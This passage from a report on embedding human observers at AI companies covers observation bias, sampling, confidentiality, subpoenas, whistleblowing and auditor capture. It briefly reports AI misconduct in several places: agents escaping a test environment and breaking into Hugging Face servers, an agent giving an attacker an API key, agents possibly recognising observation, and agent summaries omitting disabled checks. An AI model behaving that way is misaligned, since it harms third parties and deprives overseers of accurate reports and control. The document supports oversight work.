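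Spano's earlier dissertation, *Potential Sources of Observer Bias in Observational Studies of Police* (2002), looked at arrests and use of force. Officers were less likely to use force when they knew the observer less well, and more likely to use it on shifts when the observer helped them. Their behaviour in the first hour of a shift differed significantly from their behaviour later on. The amount of reactivity he found also depended on how specific the observers' accounts were, so sparse notes would presumably have hidden much of it.

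The finding on familiarity fits the idea that people relax as they get used to an observer. The finding on helping is harder to interpret. Perhaps an officer who sees the observer help feels supported and acts more freely. Friedrich had suggested something like this, reasoning that an audience makes officers cautious unless they think it is on their side. But observers may also help more on rough shifts, when officers would have used more force anyway. *Drop the clipboard and help me* found that observers' own characteristics explained their involvement with suspects far better than the situation did. That counts somewhat against the rough-shift explanation and suggests that a research team should think about whom it sends as well as what it tells them to do.

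None of these police studies could compare watched shifts with unwatched ones, because no observer was in the car to record the unwatched shifts. Hospitals can make this comparison, because staff are supposed to clean their hands at set moments and a machine can record whether they do when no observer is present.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a four-year study in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, where the researchers fitted two rooms with infrared counters. Human observers recorded compliance of 56.3% in the first phase, when they saw 1,001 opportunities for hand hygiene, and 64.7% in the second. An improved version of the electronic system recorded 40.3% from 26,421 opportunities with no human observer present.

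Reactivity may not account for all of that gap. The electronic figure covers all 24 hours, and staff may clean their hands less at night. Differences between the instruments don't explain the gap, because when humans and machines monitored at the same time in the second phase, the machines recorded 70.6%, about six points more than the humans. Using only the machine figures, the drop is larger, from 70.6% to 40.3%.

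The review *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three conditions that influence how much observation changes behaviour: many chances to comply, low compliance to begin with, and ease of complying. It also mentions a study in which adherence was three times as high under direct observation. An AI company will have routine steps that meet all three conditions. For example, opening an alert before closing it takes seconds, and a reviewer may face a hundred alerts a day. If most reviewers usually skip this step, an observer at the next desk could change their behaviour a great deal. Postponing a launch is expensive and rare, and an observer's presence seems much less likely to make a company do it.

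Hospital staff also learn to spot auditors. One person interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described a nurse getting up to warn colleagues on a ward round that the observers were outside and they should wash their hands. Some hospitals used students nobody knew as observers, but frontline staff worked out who they were after about a month.

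People are most self-conscious when an observer first arrives, which affects visiting auditors more than embedded observers. An auditor who visits for two days a year sees the company only during that period, while an embedded observer can treat the first weeks as practice and check whether later records look different. If they do, the early records should carry less weight.

### How many decisions to watch

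Suppose a company requires a written risk check before staff give an internal model new permissions, and staff skip the check in 5% of cases. An observer watches 20 of these decisions. If the decisions are independent of one another, the chance that all 20 include the check is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the observer has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one skip.

Suppose people are more careful in front of the observer and skip the check half as often. The chance of catching at least one skip then falls to 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. The chance is the same if people behave as usual but the observer fails to recognise half of the skips, which is quite possible when the observer is new to the work. If both happen, the rate of recognised skips falls to 1.25%.

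| Rate of skips the observer can detect | 20 decisions | 60 decisions | 120 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 78% | 95% |
| 1.25% | 22% | 53% | 78% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one skip, the observer needs to watch about 60 decisions if nobody reacts to being observed, and about 120 if the reaction halves the rate of skips.

A clean record over a few decisions also doesn't show that skips are rare. If the true skip rate were 14%, an observer would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no skips in 20 decisions. A result of "20 out of 20" therefore makes only rates well above 14% unlikely. If being watched halves the rate, the rate on ordinary days could still be as high as 28%.

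The assumption most likely to fail is that decisions are independent of each other. If a company has many teams of equal size, and one team in twenty never does the check while the others always do, the overall rate of skipped checks is still 5%. But an observer who picks one team at random and watches 20 of its decisions has only a 5% chance of finding the problem. Watching one decision in each of 20 randomly chosen teams raises that chance to 64%. Moving between teams gives each one less time to get used to the observer, though, so a reasonable compromise might be to stay with two or three teams and make short, randomly timed visits to the others.

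The calculation also assumes that every decision could have been sampled. If a company handles its most awkward cases in a meeting the observer doesn't know about, the observer won't see them, however many decisions they watch elsewhere.

### What Punch missed in Amsterdam

Maurice Punch, a British sociologist, ran into this problem in Amsterdam, where he went in 1974 intending to apply Reiss's methods to the city centre (Punch 1976, *Participant Observation and the Police in the Inner City of Amsterdam*). He joined a shift of about fifteen men at the Warmoesstraat station in the red-light district and patrolled with them for one month that summer and three more in early 1975, then returned for two months of interviews. On patrol he worked the same hours as the officers, including nights and dull Sunday mornings. He had told the police that he wanted to study relations between police and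 public, a purpose broad enough to get him unrestricted access to the uniformed branch without alarming anybody.

He saw officers use unnecessary force three times, but concluded that the other abuses familiar from British and American research, including corruption, were "largely absent". He acknowledged that he might have missed a hidden police world, but he doubted it.

In April 1977 investigators arrested eight Amsterdam policemen, including four from the plain-clothes squad at the Warmoesstraat. The case concerned money, presents and baskets of fruit from people in the illegal gambling and drug trades. Six stood trial, and the court fined five for accepting gifts and small sums and acquitted the sixth. In his 2009 book, Punch writes that he had spent about eighteen months in the field and was getting ready to leave when a senior officer mentioned corruption to him. He had not known it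 was going on around him.

The observer missed the corruption partly because he had little to do with the detectives or the plain-clothes squad at that stage. When he entered Chinese establishments with uniformed officers, the owners routinely offered food, drink and cigars, but the officers always refused in his presence. Some officers who knew about the corruption kept it from him at first.

Punch's sample was also skewed. The police psychologist who arranged his access had picked the shift for him, avoiding men who seemed too fanatical or too idle. His first partner, Willem, stopped and checked so many people that Punch's figures for contacts with the public came out too high. Punch realised this only on his second visit, when he patrolled with others, though winter was also a quieter season. Later he could choose his own patrols, and he increasingly chose the more talkative half of the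 group and cars, which got the more interesting calls. A sampling scheme like Reiss's takes that choice away from the observer.

But random sampling of uniformed patrols would not have exposed the plain-clothes squad either. Punch had adopted an argument from the sociologist Howard Becker that people can't keep up an act for long, because their work matters more to them than the observer does. This is plausible for a street fight, where an officer has to react at once, and Punch did see officers lose their tempers. But the men taking money from gambling houses didn't need to keep up an act, because they only had to leave him behind. Observers are therefore better placed to find misconduct that people fall into under pressure than misconduct they arrange in private. At an AI company, they would be more likely to see a tired reviewer approve something without proper scrutiny than two executives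 agree to hide a result.

*Incident reporting* (2011) is more hopeful that corruption can be observed. It proposes searching public places for visible incidents and coding them against a benchmark. This might work for bribes paid at the roadside, but probably not for those paid in private.

Other methods might not have worked better in Amsterdam. Detectives later told Punch that they had based official statements on anonymous informants who did not exist, so an auditor relying on those files would have been misled. Interviews about corruption would also have been unreliable, because officers generally didn't think the word applied to these gifts. Punch's long presence did eventually help. When the scandal broke, the commissioner let him stay to study it, and he interviewed four of the defendants. One officer admitted to Punch that he and his partner had taken kickbacks from local businesses.

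Punch could have looked earlier and harder for evidence against his own conclusion, and detectives were the right place to look. He wrote in his 1976 paper that he was speaking only of the uniformed branch, and that detectives clearly had far more opportunity to bend rules and accept favours. Once an account starts to take shape, ethnographers deliberately seek out cases that might contradict it. They ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong, then go where they would be most likely to see it.

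An observer at an AI company might come to believe, after two months, that anyone there can hold up a launch. The observer should test this by finding a launch that went ahead over somebody's objections and talking to the person who objected, preferably after they have moved to another team. The observer could also ask to sit in with whichever group the others describe as difficult. If the company refuses, the observer should report the belief along with what they could not check. Writing down the expected finding before each attempt would help, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an awkward case was an exception.

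### Watching work that AI agents do

AI agents now do much of the work at an AI company, including writing code, running experiments and checking one another's results. These agents are programs built on a model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An observer sitting beside an engineer may see little more than the engineer typing a sentence every twenty minutes. The events that matter are in the logs, which can record the agents' instructions, the commands they ran, the files they changed, the messages they exchanged and often some written reasoning.

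Logs make an observer's work easier in some ways. They cover nights and weekends, as the infrared counters did in São Paulo, and the observer can draw a random sample from them months later instead of having to be present when the work happens. If the logs are complete, an observer who wants to know whether agents ran a required safety test before changing a training script could check every change in the quarter, and would have little need to sample for steps like this.

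Missing steps are harder to count than completed ones. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring* used sanitiser dispensers connected by Wi-Fi to measure the effect of being observed in intensive care. The dispensers counted each use, but the researchers had to relate the counts to a standard patient, although the need for hand-cleaning varied widely between patients. A log of safety tests has the same weakness. It can show that agents ran 300 tests last month, but not whether the rules required 310 or 3,000. Finding that out requires understanding the work, which is a good reason for the observer to spend time with the people who set the tasks.

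Observers also need the raw logs. An agent usually ends a task with a summary of what it did, and busy staff may read nothing else. Like a patrol officer's own report, the summary is written by the party whose work is in question, and it can leave out a failed attempt or a disabled check. The model's written reasoning is closer to the work but may still omit what led the model to act as it did. The observer should draw the sample of logs, so that the company does not control what gets reviewed, and should find out who can edit or delete the originals.

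People still write an agent's instructions, decide what it may access, approve its requests and read the alerts about it. It is useful for an observer to be in the room at these points. Suppose an agent asks for internet access at ten to five, and the log records an engineer's approval six seconds later. An observer at the next desk could see whether the engineer had spent the previous ten minutes discussing the request with a colleague or had clicked without reading it, which the log doesn't record. The observer could also notice that the whole team clicks faster towards the end of the day.

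An observer who can both read the logs and sit with a review team could run a test of reactivity that the police researchers could not. The observer could choose at random which days to sit with the team, then use the logs to compare how long reviewers spent on each alert on those days and on the others. If reviewers averaged 90 seconds with the observer there and 30 without, the observer would know roughly how far to discount what they saw. Hospital researchers can also compare open with hidden observation, as Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) did in Taiwan in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*. Few AI companies would agree to hidden observers, and staff would have good reason to object. Comparing logs avoids the deception if staff know about it, but it will underestimate the effect if staff become more careful every day because the observer can read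 the logs.

Agents might react to observation too. Apollo Research has raised the concern that models can recognise tests, and an agent with access to the company's chat could similarly learn of the observer's visit by coming across a discussion of it. The simplest precaution is to keep the observer's plans out of any system that the agents can read.

A thousand agent runs may reflect only one decision by the company, if one engineer wrote a template without the safety step and the agents copied it. The observer should count templates, settings and approvals as well as runs. Otherwise a single omission will look like a widespread habit, and a single good template will make the whole company look careful.

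Nobody can read all of these logs, so observers will need AI models to search them. A model from another developer is probably a better choice than one from the observed company, because the company's own model might share the blind spots of the agents it is checking. Whichever model they use, observers should also read a random sample of the logs it did not flag, to find out what kind of thing it misses.

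## Confidentiality for the people observed and for the company

After a few months in an AI company, an observer has a lot of material that could do harm if it got out. Some of it could hurt the people who talked, such as a note that an engineer thinks her manager hid a test result, and some could hurt the company, such as a description of how it trains its models. The engineer mostly needs protection from people inside the company, while the company needs protection from people outside it, so a measure that protects one can expose the other.

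### Protecting the people who talk

Observers usually start by promising not to name anyone. *Evidentiary Privilege for Researchers* points out that many studies of police would be impossible without that promise. The simplest way to keep it is to use pseudonyms. *Writing the Other, Inscribing the Self* (Warren, Archer and colleagues, 2000) describes how Warren taught graduate students to put false names into their field notes from the start and to change small details, such as writing that a woman had five children when she had six. She told them not to change a person's race, or a woman's age from forty-five to sixty, because that could change the meaning of what they had seen.

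Someone checking a safety claim has less room to disguise people by changing their details. If the report describes an engineer as a product manager, it misstates who knew about a failed test, which may be the whole finding.

Pseudonyms also hide people's identities better from strangers than from those who know the setting. Warren wrote a book about gay men in a place she called Sun City. When she visited one of them after it came out, he had redecorated his home, and he later told her sarcastically that she had given "a perfect description of my house". An AI company's staff would presumably recognise a colleague's pet phrase just as easily, and they would already know which company the report was about.

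Observers can also replace names with codes and store the list linking codes to names in a different place or with a different person. This makes it harder for someone who steals only the notes to identify the people in them. But the notes still contain job titles, dates and quotations, so anyone who was at a meeting they describe can work out who "P7" is without the list.

People on small teams are the hardest to disguise. Suppose ten people monitor a company's internal models, three of them are senior, and the observer writes that a senior member of the team objected to a launch. Readers who know the team can narrow the objector down to three people. If the observer adds that the objector used to work at a university, those readers may be able to identify the person.

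Reporting totals helps, but totals can still give people away. A report that all ten members of a team have skipped a check exposes everybody. If the figure is four out of ten in one report and three out of nine in the next, after somebody has left, the remaining staff can guess what the leaver admitted. The observer could wait for similar accounts from several teams and report one figure for the department. This is safer, but readers can't tell which team has the problem.

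### Protecting the company's secrets

METR tests models before release, so it has had to develop ways to keep developers' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which staff mark on documents and chat channels. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating a model can see what it produces. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

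The policy also warns that people can easily reveal a secret by accident, for example through a meeting title on the screen outside a room or a bet on a public prediction market. Even truthfully saying "we don't have access to that model" is risky, because people can infer something when the speaker declines to say it at other times.

AI companies can add physical controls. They can let the observer read the most sensitive documents only in a secure room, without a phone, and require the observer to do everything else on a company laptop that blocks copying. These controls make it hard to carry off a large file. They do much less to protect an idea that fits in one sentence, because the observer can remember it.

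Outside groups also have to defend themselves against hackers, who may find them easier targets than the developers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from earlier that year. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that an AI model had largely written. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login. An attacker found the site and asked an agent for the key to METR's account for public models, which the agent gave them. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much model access and partly because the developer was providing it free, so there was no spending limit.

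The May incident came closer to the developers' secrets. Attackers who seemed to want access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left the database behind its public transcript viewer open to queries, and a bug made unpublished data reachable. The database also contained some output from sensitive models, which should not have been there. METR took the query page down when it learned of the attack, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually found.

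METR believes that the attackers took nothing sensitive in either incident. They had tried the query page in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. This is METR's own account, although an outside security firm validated its findings on the March theft. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

METR already had strict written rules when sensitive data ended up in the wrong database by mistake. A company can reasonably cite this mistake when it refuses to let an observer's notes leave the building, and it would have even more reason to worry about a lone academic with no security staff. METR ranks training methods, release dates and internal incidents among the most sensitive information, and an embedded observer would hear about all of these in everyday conversation.

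### Where the two duties conflict

If the company takes the obvious step of making the observer keep everything on a company laptop, its administrators will usually be able to read the engineer's complaint about her manager. Even without the notes, the company could learn a good deal from badge and calendar records, which might show that she met the observer the day before management received a pointed question about that test.

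Checking facts with the company carries the same risk. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. When Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that somebody talked.

It would probably be best to store technical material and notes about people separately. Code, logs and training records would stay on company machines. The observer would keep notes about people on their own encrypted device, with codes instead of names and no technical detail. Before these notes left the building, they could be checked by an employee of the observer's institution whom the company trusts with its secrets. That person would have a written duty not to tell the company who said what.

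Some notes contain personal and company information that can't be separated. For example, "She objected when they raised the failure threshold from 2% to 5%" describes both a person's actions and a confidential test. The observer could keep such notes on site in a locked cabinet that the company has no key to. There would still be some risk of a leak for the company and of exposure for the staff, and the observer should explain this to people before they talk.

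### When courts want the notes

None of these arrangements can stop a subpoena, a legal order to hand over material or testify. American legislatures and courts have not given researchers an absolute privilege, as FindLaw's *Countering the Excessive Subpoena for Scholarly Research* explains. Judges generally weigh the value of the research and its promises of confidentiality against the need for the evidence, so the outcome depends a lot on who is asking and why.

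Van Maanen faced a demand for his police field notes over an alleged case of police brutality in 1970, known as the Blazier incident. Warren and colleagues recount that he kept the notes confidential on what he called "feeble grounds", while his published papers went into the record. This let him keep his promise of anonymity to the police. But the notes may also have contained evidence about whether officers had beaten someone, so keeping them secret may have hurt the other side in the case.

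Researchers have had less success protecting confidentiality when prosecutors wanted evidence of a crime. Rik Scarce, a doctoral student in sociology, was studying radical activists when a federal grand jury questioned him about break-ins at laboratories. He refused to answer some of the questions, and in 1993 a judge held him in contempt of court. He spent 159 days in jail. The prime suspect had been his house sitter, so the government could argue that Scarce was a possible witness as well as a scholar.

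Mario Brajuha was writing his dissertation about a Long Island restaurant where he worked as a waiter. After a fire there, detectives asked for his notes. In *In Re Grand Jury Subpoena Dated January 4, 1984*, a district court weighed the public interest in letting a serious scholar keep research notes confidential against the government's need for them, and sided with Brajuha. An appeals court reversed the ruling. Brajuha eventually agreed to hand over the notes with the confidential material removed.

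Boston College had a collection of recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. The interviewers had promised to keep each recording sealed until the speaker's death. *Boston College's Defense of the Belfast Project* recounts that in March 2011 the British government asked the US Justice Department for help under a treaty between the two countries, and a subpoena for material from two interviews followed. Further demands concerned the abduction and killing of Jean McConville in 1972. The college and the project's researchers fought the demands, and in 2013 an appeals court cut the number of interviews to be handed over from 85 to 11, which then went to the police in Northern Ireland.

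The college's contract with the project's director promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed. The forms the interviewees signed left out that limit, so the interviewees took a risk nobody had described to them. An observer in an AI company should tell staff plainly that a court might obtain the notes, even if some staff then decide not to talk.

Shamus Khan's case is probably the most like a study of an AI company, because he named the institution he studied. Khan, a sociologist, spent 2004–2005 observing St. Paul's, an American boarding school, and wrote a book about it. The family of a pupil who had accused another pupil of sexual assault later sued the school. In October 2017 their lawyers demanded everything Khan had on the school, although he had done his research almost a decade before the alleged assault.

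Khan (2018), in *The Subpoena of Ethnographic Data*, explains why removing names from his notes gave him little protection. His emails still contained names, and the lawyers who subpoenaed him could question him under oath about what he remembered. He had moved most of his notes abroad on one lawyer's advice, but other lawyers later disagreed about whether this would have helped. His university, Columbia, refused to defend him because a different university had approved the research, and that university never replied. Law firms wanted $10,000 to $15,000 up front. After his own lawyer objected, the lawyers who had subpoenaed him dropped the subpoena but kept the right to revive it, and the lawsuit later settled.

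Khan's lawyer relied on a 1998 case in which Microsoft wanted interview material from two business scholars, Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie, to defend itself in an antitrust suit. A federal appeals court refused, reasoning that sources would stop confiding in academics if anyone could subpoena the academics' material. The ruling is encouraging for anyone studying a technology company, but *Who's Quashing Who?* (2014) describes it as narrow and reports that some critics think it was a fluke.

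Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, where federal appeals go to the Ninth Circuit. That court upheld the contempt order against Scarce in 1993. Less than two years later, it protected the notes of Ronald Watkins, a book author who had interviewed the founder of U-Haul (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Book author wins right to keep notes confidential*, 1995). Lawyers in a libel suit wanted the notes, but Watkins was not a party to the suit and nobody was investigating a crime. So an observer at either company would probably have a decent chance of resisting a demand from somebody suing the company, but a poor chance if a grand jury was investigating a break-in by one of the company's models.

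An observer can prepare for this by leaving out names that the study doesn't need and agreeing beforehand who will pay for a lawyer. Destroying the notes is a more drastic option. Khan argues against it because the material takes so long to collect, and a verifier has the further problem that nobody could then check a disputed finding. It may be enough to destroy the key to the names on a date fixed in advance. (Destroying it after a subpoena arrives could be a crime.)

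### Two federal shields for research data

A US federal statute, 34 U.S.C. § 10231, gives stronger protection to research and statistics funded through the Justice Department's grant programmes. Researchers may reveal information that identifies a private person only for the purposes of the research. The information is immune from legal process, and no one can use it in court without the consent of the person who provided it. The statute could protect a study of police patrols funded this way. A study of an AI company would qualify only if it had the same kind of grant, which seems unlikely unless the subject was something like AI-enabled crime.

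The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and some other health agencies issue Certificates of Confidentiality. In legal proceedings, a researcher who holds one must refuse to disclose identifiable, sensitive information about study participants unless they consent. There are exceptions, such as when state law requires people to report child abuse. Since 2017, NIH-funded research that collects such information has received certificates automatically, and researchers with other funding can apply if their topic falls within the agency's health mission.

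A study of how a company decides to release models probably wouldn't get a certificate of confidentiality, though a study of stress and burnout among safety staff might. Khan recommends that nearly all scholars include some health questions so that they can apply, but a couple of questions about sleep would only weakly support an application for a study of release decisions. He also warns that courts have rarely tested the certificates.

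Neither shield helps the company much, because both protect information about identifiable people. To keep a training method out of the public record, the company would have to ask the judge for a protective order limiting who could see it.

### Seeing serious wrongdoing

Suppose someone tells an observer in confidence that a team has switched off the monitoring on an internal model and told management that the monitoring is still on. Reporting this might prevent an accident, but it would break the observer's promise of confidentiality, and other staff might stop talking to the observer. If the observer keeps quiet and the model does damage, the observer will share some of the blame.

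Lawyers have faced a harsher version of this problem. Khan recounts the case of Alton Logan, who spent 26 years in prison for a murder he didn't commit. Two public defenders knew he was innocent because their own client had confessed to them. They kept the secret on the grounds that no client would speak frankly to a lawyer who might reveal a confession. Ethnographers make much the same argument about their sources, but they lack lawyers' legal privilege. Khan notes that even this privilege doesn't cover a crime that is still being planned.

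Observers deciding whether to keep something confidential can start by distinguishing past harm from future harm. If somebody skipped a check last spring, an observer can keep quiet to protect a source and still include the finding in the report. But if the monitoring is off today, people may still be able to prevent the harm if the observer tells them. Under the American Sociological Association's ethics code, which takes a somewhat similar approach, sociologists who unexpectedly learn of something clearly threatening to health or life should weigh their promise of confidentiality against their other principles. The code allows them to speak but includes little guidance about when they should.

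Khan proposes that the profession agree on clear conditions for breaking confidentiality and explain them to people before they consent to a study. For an AI company, the conditions could be quite short. Before staff said anything, the observer might promise them to keep everything confidential except an ongoing or planned act that could kill or seriously injure people.

It makes sense for the observer to first tell somebody who can fix the problem, without naming the source, and to go to the board or a public authority if nothing happens by a deadline. The deadline might be an hour for a model with access it shouldn't have, and a few weeks for a missing safeguard on a model nobody is using yet. An observer without technical training should ask a technical colleague bound by the same promises before telling anyone else, because what looks like disabled monitoring may be a routine move to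 a new system.

An observer can also report a danger without handing over all their notes. In a teaching case, the American Sociological Association's *Case 48. Legal Requests/Requirements for Confidential Data from Research Field Notes*, police investigating a robbery near a youth centre want the notes of a fieldworker there, which cover teenagers' drug use, sexual activity and problems at home. If she decided to tell the police about a robbery, she could do so without giving them all of this.

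### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who talk to outsiders also take risks. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

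OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It has not made the details public, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

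The connection with METR comes from Korbak, who said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor. The three wrote in a joint letter on 8 October that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They also denied leaking concerns about a new OpenAI model to the press, and feared that the company would use their dismissals to end or restrict METR's work.

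Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right. The two accounts may both be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. The fear that OpenAI would stop working with METR has not come true, since METR was among the four groups in the November pilot.

For embedded observation, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. Wang said they would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. An engineer who can't tell which facts she may share with an observer will probably share very few. A company could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may discuss and treating anything within that scope as authorised. It could also promise to put any accusation of a breach in writing.

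### Whistleblower protection

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects those employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

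An employee can take these concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators and researchers aren't on the list, so the Act would not obviously have protected Korbak's conversations with METR. An older California law protects employees in general who report suspected violations of the law, but it mainly covers reports to public bodies or to people in the company who can deal with the violation. Much of what an observer would want to hear, such as doubts about a rushed test, involves no violation.

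The observer is usually not an employee, so SB 53's rules against retaliation would not stop the company from ending the visit. The observer can still report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, as any member of the public can under SB 53. Federal trade secret law gives anyone immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity would not cover publishing the secret in a report.

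European law covers more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of its AI Act, and they protect contractors and self-employed people as well as employees. They still cover only reports about breaches of the law. To protect an engineer who tells an observer about something lawful but worrying, the company would have to promise in the access agreement not to punish her, and give her a way to enforce that promise herself.

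## How observers lose their independence and what limits it

Staff will say more to an observer they trust to protect them, and after a few months of such conversations the observer will probably like some of the staff. Capture often begins this way, without a bribe, and other people may notice that the observer's judgement has shifted before the observer does.

### Four routes to capture

Observers can lose their independence through friendship and gratitude. Suppose an engineer has spent many hours explaining a monitoring system to an observer, who later sees her close forty alerts without opening them. The observer knows the engineer was up until three in the morning fixing a fault, and writes that the team was "under pressure". That description may be fair, but the observer would probably have judged a stranger more harshly.

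Observers can also adopt the insiders' outlook without becoming anyone's friend. For example, an observer might note in the first week that nobody reads a certain kind of alert. By the tenth week, after hearing many times that these alerts are false alarms, the observer might stop recording that they go unread. The staff may be right, in which case the observer has learned something, but an observer who had only absorbed the team's habits would feel just as well informed.

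The hope of future access affects institutions as well as individual observers. A university or evaluator that wants to return has a reason to criticize gently, even if the observer it sent disliked the developer's staff. Alcadipani was under this pressure when he studied the police.

The last way observers can lose their independence is by hoping for a job at the company they observe. AI companies hire people with much the same skills as their evaluators, and they can pay more. An observer who might apply to the company in two years will hesitate to embarrass its head of safety.

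Observers can lose their independence in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another. Replacing an observer every few months prevents long friendships with the company's staff, but the replacement may be just as interested in a job there.

### Why observers can't simply keep their distance

An observer who eats alone and declines every invitation would stay independent but might learn little more than a visiting auditor. Van Maanen and Punch both learned things through long contact with police officers that a stranger probably would not have. Spano's findings on the use of force suggest that officers may also behave better than usual in front of a stranger.

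Suppose a team takes ten shortcuts in a quarter. A distant observer hears about two and reports both. A friendlier one hears about eight, talks themselves into excusing three, and reports five. The friendlier observer's report is biased but more informative. Its omissions are dangerous if the three excused shortcuts are the worst ones, and readers would have no way of knowing whether they are. They could well be, because people tend to explain serious lapses at greater length than trivial ones.

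The sensible aim is therefore to keep most of the closeness and limit the excusing. It helps to know how large the bias is.

### Factory auditors who go back

The best figures on familiarity between auditors and the people they audit come from factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers followed rules on matters such as child labour, wages and emergency exits, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

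| What was different about the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women rather than all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed rather than all men | Almost 0.5 more |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 0.6 fewer |

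A returning auditor sees a factory that has been audited before and may have fixed some of its problems since. Short and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each factory with itself and adjusting for how many audits it had already had. The auditing company also told them that it assigned auditors mostly by language and availability. Returning auditors are therefore unlikely to have found fewer violations just because the company sent them to better factories.

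A drop of 0.3 is only about 4%, but these auditors only made repeat visits, whereas an embedded observer spends months with the same people. The effect on the observer could be much larger, though we can't estimate how much larger from the factory figures.

The study also can't show why the drop occurred. Returning auditors might go easy on managers they know, or they might look for the same kinds of problem as last time and miss new ones. The second could happen without favouritism, for example if an observer found several skipped risk checks in the spring and was still looking for skipped checks in the autumn.

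General experience had a different effect from familiarity with a particular factory. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, although each extra year of experience made less difference. This suggests that experienced observers are worth keeping, but that it may be better to move them to new sites.

### Reporters who travelled with the troops

In 2003 the US military attached more than 600 journalists to units invading Iraq. The journalists ate, slept and travelled with the troops, and relied on them for protection. *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) tested whether embedding affected what journalists wrote, using 291 articles from four American newspapers. The articles covered the first five days of ground operations in Iraq in 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and the Gulf War in 1991.

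Articles by embedded reporters averaged 4.27 on a seven-point scale of tone towards the military, where 4 is the midpoint, while those by non-embedded reporters averaged 3.42. Embedded reporters also portrayed individual troops as more trustworthy (4.66 out of five, compared with 3.92).

The study has some weaknesses. Four public affairs staff from the Department of Defense rated the articles. Pfau and colleagues point out that any sympathy for the military would have raised both groups' scores, but the raters also recorded whether each reporter was embedded, so they knew which articles came from embedded reporters. The comparison also combined all three wars, so part of the gap may reflect differences between them. However, average tone differed by at most 0.4 points from war to war, less than half the gap between embedded and non-embedded reporters.

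A favorable article can still be accurate. A reporter who rides with a platoon may have good reasons to think well of it, and a score of 4.27 is barely above neutral. Still, one correspondent said, "We absolutely want our unit to be successful," and embedded television reporters often said "we" when describing the advance. Engineers and observers don't depend on each other for survival, so they will probably bond more slowly than people under fire. But the articles came from only five days of fighting, and an observer may stay for months.

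The largest difference was in what the articles covered. On a five-point scale of how far a story focused on particular people and events rather than the wider war, embedded reporters' stories scored 4.56 and other reporters' stories scored 2.82. An observer who sits with one safety team could similarly describe its work vividly and accurately but miss that executives had stopped consulting the team.

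### Bank examiners with offices in the banks

Brundage and colleagues cite bank supervision as a precedent for embedded auditors, but it is a discouraging one in some respects. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had staff in offices inside major banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed. Beim (2014) told the Senate that he had already done one study for the New York Fed. He might have hoped for more such work. Dudley gave him unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), and Beim interviewed dozens of employees.

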